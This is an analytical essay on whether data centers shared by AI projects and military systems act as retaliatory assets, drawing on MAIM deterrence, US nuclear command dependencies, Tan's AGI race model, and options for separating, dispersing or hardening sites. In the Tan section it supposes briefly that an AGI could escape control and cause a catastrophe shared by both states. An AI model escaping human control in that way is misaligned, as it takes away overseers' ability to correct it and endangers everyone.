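The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that American nuclear command has 250 separate systems. Infrared satellites detect a missile within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track it. The military checks that the two agree because they work on different physical principles, so one fault is unlikely to affect both. If the President decides to retaliate, command posts send a launch message to the submarines, missile crews and bombers. The main posts are in the Pentagon and at Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha, with others in aircraft in case an enemy destroys those on the ground.

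| Force | What it needs to retaliate | Known link to a cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | The missiles on board and a launch message, which an E-6B aircraft can relay | None for the launch message |
| Land-based missiles | A working silo and a launch message; an E-6B can also launch the missiles from the air | None for the launch message |
| Bombers | Enough warning to take off, a launch message and, for long flights, refueling | Software that plans tanker flights |

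Bombers are linked to the cloud indirectly, through the tankers that refuel them. Munoz reports in *USAF migrates air tasking software into cloud* that the Air Force has moved the main flight-planning tool of Air Mobility Command, which operates its tankers, to a cloud. Losing the tool could make it harder to arrange refueling during a long campaign, but it would matter less to bombers whose crews had already planned their flights and tankers. It is unclear whether the cloud belongs to a commercial company.

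Nuclear planning also relies heavily on software. Strategic Command prepares options for the President with ISPAN, a network of 17 programs, according to Newell's *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software*. In 2012 DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, described one part meant to plan for all American strategic nuclear forces and another that let several commands plan together online during a crisis. Neither Newell nor DOT&E says that ISPAN runs in a commercial cloud. If ISPAN failed, commanders would struggle to write new plans, but they would presumably have copies of the existing ones.

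GovCIO Media & Research's *Nuclear Security Administration Targets Commercial Cloud For Classified Data* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear stockpile, plans to use commercial cloud technology for classified systems. A long outage could delay work on warheads, but it would not stop a submarine from firing the ones it already carries.

The Pentagon's stated preference was to run nuclear command on its own computers. About a decade ago, DISA's chief technology officer called nuclear command "a great example" of work that needs a private cloud, according to ExecutiveGov. DISA's position at the time was that it would not run nuclear command from a commercial provider's buildings. Officials have good reason for this because, as Cortino and Murphy explain, the system must always carry out a presidential order to launch and must never allow a launch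 without one. An intruder in a shared control plane could threaten both requirements.

Nuclear command isn't completely separate from commercial infrastructure, and the separation may be weakening. Cortino and Murphy report that nuclear communications already use some commercial infrastructure, and that the Pentagon is moving them to internet-like networks that it may not have tested for every wartime condition. The Congressional Research Service says defense officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command, and have sought to use commercial systems for future improvements. For now, a strike on a data center seems more likely to affect nuclear command by cutting a shared communications line than by destroying a rented server.

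The evidence therefore supports the view that American launch orders today have little or no dependence on commercial data centers, though a secret dependence is possible. It is of little use for judging other nuclear states. In its published military tenders, for example, China is least likely to mention the systems that control its missiles.

### The case that shared data centers are retaliatory assets

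Some would argue that military use makes a data center part of a country's ability to retaliate, so striking it is much more dangerous than striking an ordinary business. The argument is most convincing for conventional forces. A government that lost a data center would be unlikely to reply with nuclear weapons, because it could lose its own cities in return. It would want to reply with conventional missiles or aircraft, and those operations depend most on software such as Maven. If it lost half its targeting capacity, it might have to choose between accepting the attack and threatening a far more destructive response.

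The victim's beliefs can be dangerous even if the real loss is small. In the earlier example, the victim put its nuclear forces on alert before it knew what had been in the buildings. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) evaluates a related risk, that attacks in a conventional war would also weaken the target's nuclear command.

Governments may also come to value AI computing as a source of military strength in its own right. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a competition in which each state tries to build up its own AI capacity and weaken its rival's by targeting chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. A state that thinks this way could see an attack on a purely commercial AI site as an attack on its future military strength.

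The main objection is that counting attacks on data centers as attempts to disarm a country makes that category too broad. Armed forces also need refineries, railways and power plants to strike back, and governments don't treat every attack on a refinery as an attempt to disarm them. American, Ukrainian and Russian forces all kept attacking after the data center strikes of 2026, although those data centers may have handled little military work. Losing 9 percent of its targeting would weaken the force but leave most of its striking power intact.

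The argument is much stronger for an attack on many sites at once. In the larger hypothetical attack, targeting loses more than half its capacity, and the victim can't be sure that its other forces aren't next. Attacks on this scale are at the top of the MAIM escalation ladder, and a government that launched one could hardly expect its rival to believe that it cared only about AI.

### The case that the effect would be small

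The opposite view is that no attack on commercial data centers could disarm a major power. A submarine at sea carries its missiles and crew and needs only a short message to fire. Ships and brigades already deployed have their own radars, radios and ammunition. An enemy that destroyed every commercial data center in the United States would still have to expect nuclear retaliation.

The public evidence supports this view for American nuclear forces, but surviving submarines may not deter smaller attacks. A threat to launch their missiles is believable after a nuclear attack, but much less so after the loss of two data center buildings. A state with only its submarines left might have no proportionate response to a smaller attack. An enemy that understood this could keep destroying data centers a few at a time, confident that the state would not start a nuclear war over any single strike.

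Hendrycks and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that these forces will always be safe. They suggest that advanced AI might reveal the location of submarines and mobile missile launchers. Work done in a data center could therefore endanger the forces that make a data center strike survivable. A state might then attack a rival's AI project to protect its second-strike capability. The rival could see the attack as a threat to its own second-strike capability, and both governments would then believe they were acting defensively.

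### The case that shared use deters attacks

Shared use might also protect data centers by making an attack riskier. A state considering a strike on a rival's AI project has to weigh the benefit against the risk of war. Suppose it rates the benefit of stopping the project at 50 and the harm from a war at 200. If the site is purely commercial and the chance of war is 10 percent, the expected harm is 20 and the strike looks worthwhile. If the site also holds military programs and the chance is 40 percent, the expected harm is 80 and the state should hold back.

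A government could try to strengthen this effect by promising to retaliate. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* proposes that the United States extend its protection to technology companies without specifying which ones, and respond to the first test of that commitment with "decisive force". The foreign servers that run Ukraine's Delta already have similar protection, since hitting them could bring Russia into a war with NATO.

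But this protection undermines MAIM, because threats to attack a rival's AI sites aren't credible if attacking them is too dangerous. A government that wanted to finish a superintelligence project could put military programs on the same campus to deter rivals from striking it. If they struck anyway, the government would have put its own civilians and armed forces at risk.

The possibility that armed forces use a data center may protect it during a crisis but make an attack more likely once a war has begun. By then, the attacker has less to lose by provoking the other side, and military use can make the building a lawful target. Iran and Russia both cited military use as a reason to attack data centers.

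A state that fears the project enough may also attack despite the heavier consequences. In the example, the state holds back because stopping the project is worth only 50 to it. If it believed the project would end its independence, which it values at 500, it would attack in both cases.

### If the loser of an AI race could not strike back

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan describes as AI able to perform every human cognitive task at superhuman speed. In the model, the first state to deploy AGI gains dominance over the second, which gets roughly nothing. But if the AGI escapes control, both suffer the same catastrophe.

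In Tan's model, a bigger catastrophe doesn't make both states more careful, and an example with invented numbers helps explain why. Suppose AGI has a 90 percent chance of working, which would be worth 100 to the first state and nothing to the second. The other 10 percent of the time, each state loses 1,000.

| | State that deploys first | State that comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if AGI works | 90% × 100 = 90 | 90% × 0 = 0 |
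| Loss from catastrophe | 10% × 1,000 = 100 | 10% × 1,000 = 100 |
| Expected result | −10 | −100 |

Both states would do better if neither deployed AGI. But a state that expects its rival to deploy is better off by 90 if it deploys first. If the harm from a catastrophe doubles, the state's result is −110 if it deploys first and −200 if its rival does. The difference is still 90 because each state suffers the catastrophe no matter who deploys. Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

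In this model, a state that loses the race also loses its military independence and cannot retaliate. The threat in MAIM would therefore have to deter the rival before it finished its project. In nuclear deterrence, submarines can still retaliate after an attack. A state that expected no chance to retaliate later would be tempted to strike early, when it knew least about whether the project was dangerous and what else the data center was used for.

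The cancellation does not apply to a war that the strike itself causes, since that war happens only if a state attacks. So shared use could still deter an attack in Tan's world, but only if the attacker feared that war more than losing the race.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner would gain such complete control. The loser could still deter an attack if it kept even a few submarines the winner could not find, so it would have less reason to bomb data centers beforehand. They also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI, and consider it particularly plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They prefer international cooperation and allow only that "carefully crafted" deterrence might help.

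The disagreement is mostly about a technology whose military effects nobody has observed. Tan's model assumes that the winner takes everything and shows what follows. For that assumption to hold against a nuclear state, AGI would have to defeat the state's submarines, missiles and bombers before any of them could be used. Even if the assumption is wrong, a leader who believed this was about to happen could order a strike.

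### Separating military and AI sites

In a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Connor Martin attributes the vulnerability of data centers to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. Martin contrasts them with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026, because data centers can't be moved when a crisis begins. Governments can instead separate military work from AI projects, spread it over more sites or protect the buildings, and each choice affects deterrence differently.

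If military systems and AI training ran at separate sites, a limited strike on an AI project would be much easier to recognize as limited. The attacked state would lose the training run but keep its targeting map. That would weaken the case for calling the site a retaliatory asset and make MAIM's threats easier to carry out without a wider war. But a rival might also become more willing to attack the AI site, because shared military use would no longer protect it.

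It has this calming effect only if the rival believes in it and the victim's own leaders know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a data center and report whether it was building a destabilizing model, without revealing code or secrets. A similar inspection might confirm that a site held no military programs. But each site cleared this way would help an enemy work out where the military programs were, so armed forces would probably resist such checks.

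Concentrating military computing in its own building can create a new weakness. South Korea's separate defense data center brought together more than a thousand military systems, and North Korean hackers stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files from it in 2016, according to War on the Rocks. A single missile could also physically damage such a site. A military that separates its computing from that of civilian customers therefore needs several separate sites.

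### Spreading military work over more sites

General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, argued for dispersal by asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread over 400 of them (quoted in Hays and Mineiro, *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, 2024). The same reasoning applies to data centers. If a targeting program can run fully on any five of 20 sites, an enemy has to disable 16 to keep it from running fully.

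*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers out and treating them as critical infrastructure. Spreading them out would greatly reduce the military loss from a strike on any one site and give leaders more time to find out what the attacker wanted. Another essay in War on the Rocks argues that countries should now measure their strategic depth by the resilience of their data and computing, because long-range weapons have made distance less protective.

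The military could send some of its computing with the troops, as the Pentagon already plans. The Marines are also looking at networks that would keep AI tools working when the cloud fails (Tucker 2026, *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*). The software company Ditto says it can connect devices over whatever links the customer has. Computers in the field would be hard to destroy from a distance but would have far less computing power than a large data center.

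However, dispersal depends on communications, as it does for Ukraine's data abroad. If all 20 sites in the example used the same two cables, an enemy might need only two strikes to cut them off.

If an AI project were spread out, by contrast, a rival that could once stop a training run by hitting one site might have to hit ten. That larger attack would kill more people and could look like the start of a disarming strike. MAIM is therefore safer if military work is widely dispersed while AI training stays in a few recognizable places. But a government worried about losing its AI project has little reason to keep its training concentrated.

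AI companies are building very large sites for their own reasons. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that these sites will become high-value targets and that new clusters of data centers could change defense planning in the Indo-Pacific. If armed forces rent space at these sites, military work will become more concentrated too.

### Hardening the sites

Hardening means making a building harder to destroy, for example with air defenses, thicker walls or spare cooling equipment. Governments can go further and build data centers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground AI data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that its total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, later expansion might be nearly impossible, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage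 the project.

A small military installation is much easier to protect. A targeting program that needs a few hundred servers could fit in a bunker, and a state that knew the program would survive could wait before responding to an attack. Such hardening makes war by misunderstanding less likely and supports the view that striking a data center would do little to disarm a major power.

Hardening AI training sites could provoke an attack. Rivals might see it as preparation to finish a superintelligence project without fear of sabotage, and they could attack during the years of construction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend agreements not to fortify these sites. They compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defenses so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

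A government can't easily follow both pieces of advice if the two kinds of work share a site. At Fort Bliss, for example, air defenses that protected the Army's computers would probably also protect the commercial AI data center next to them. A rival would see a fortified AI site, even though the Army could truthfully say that it was defending its own equipment.
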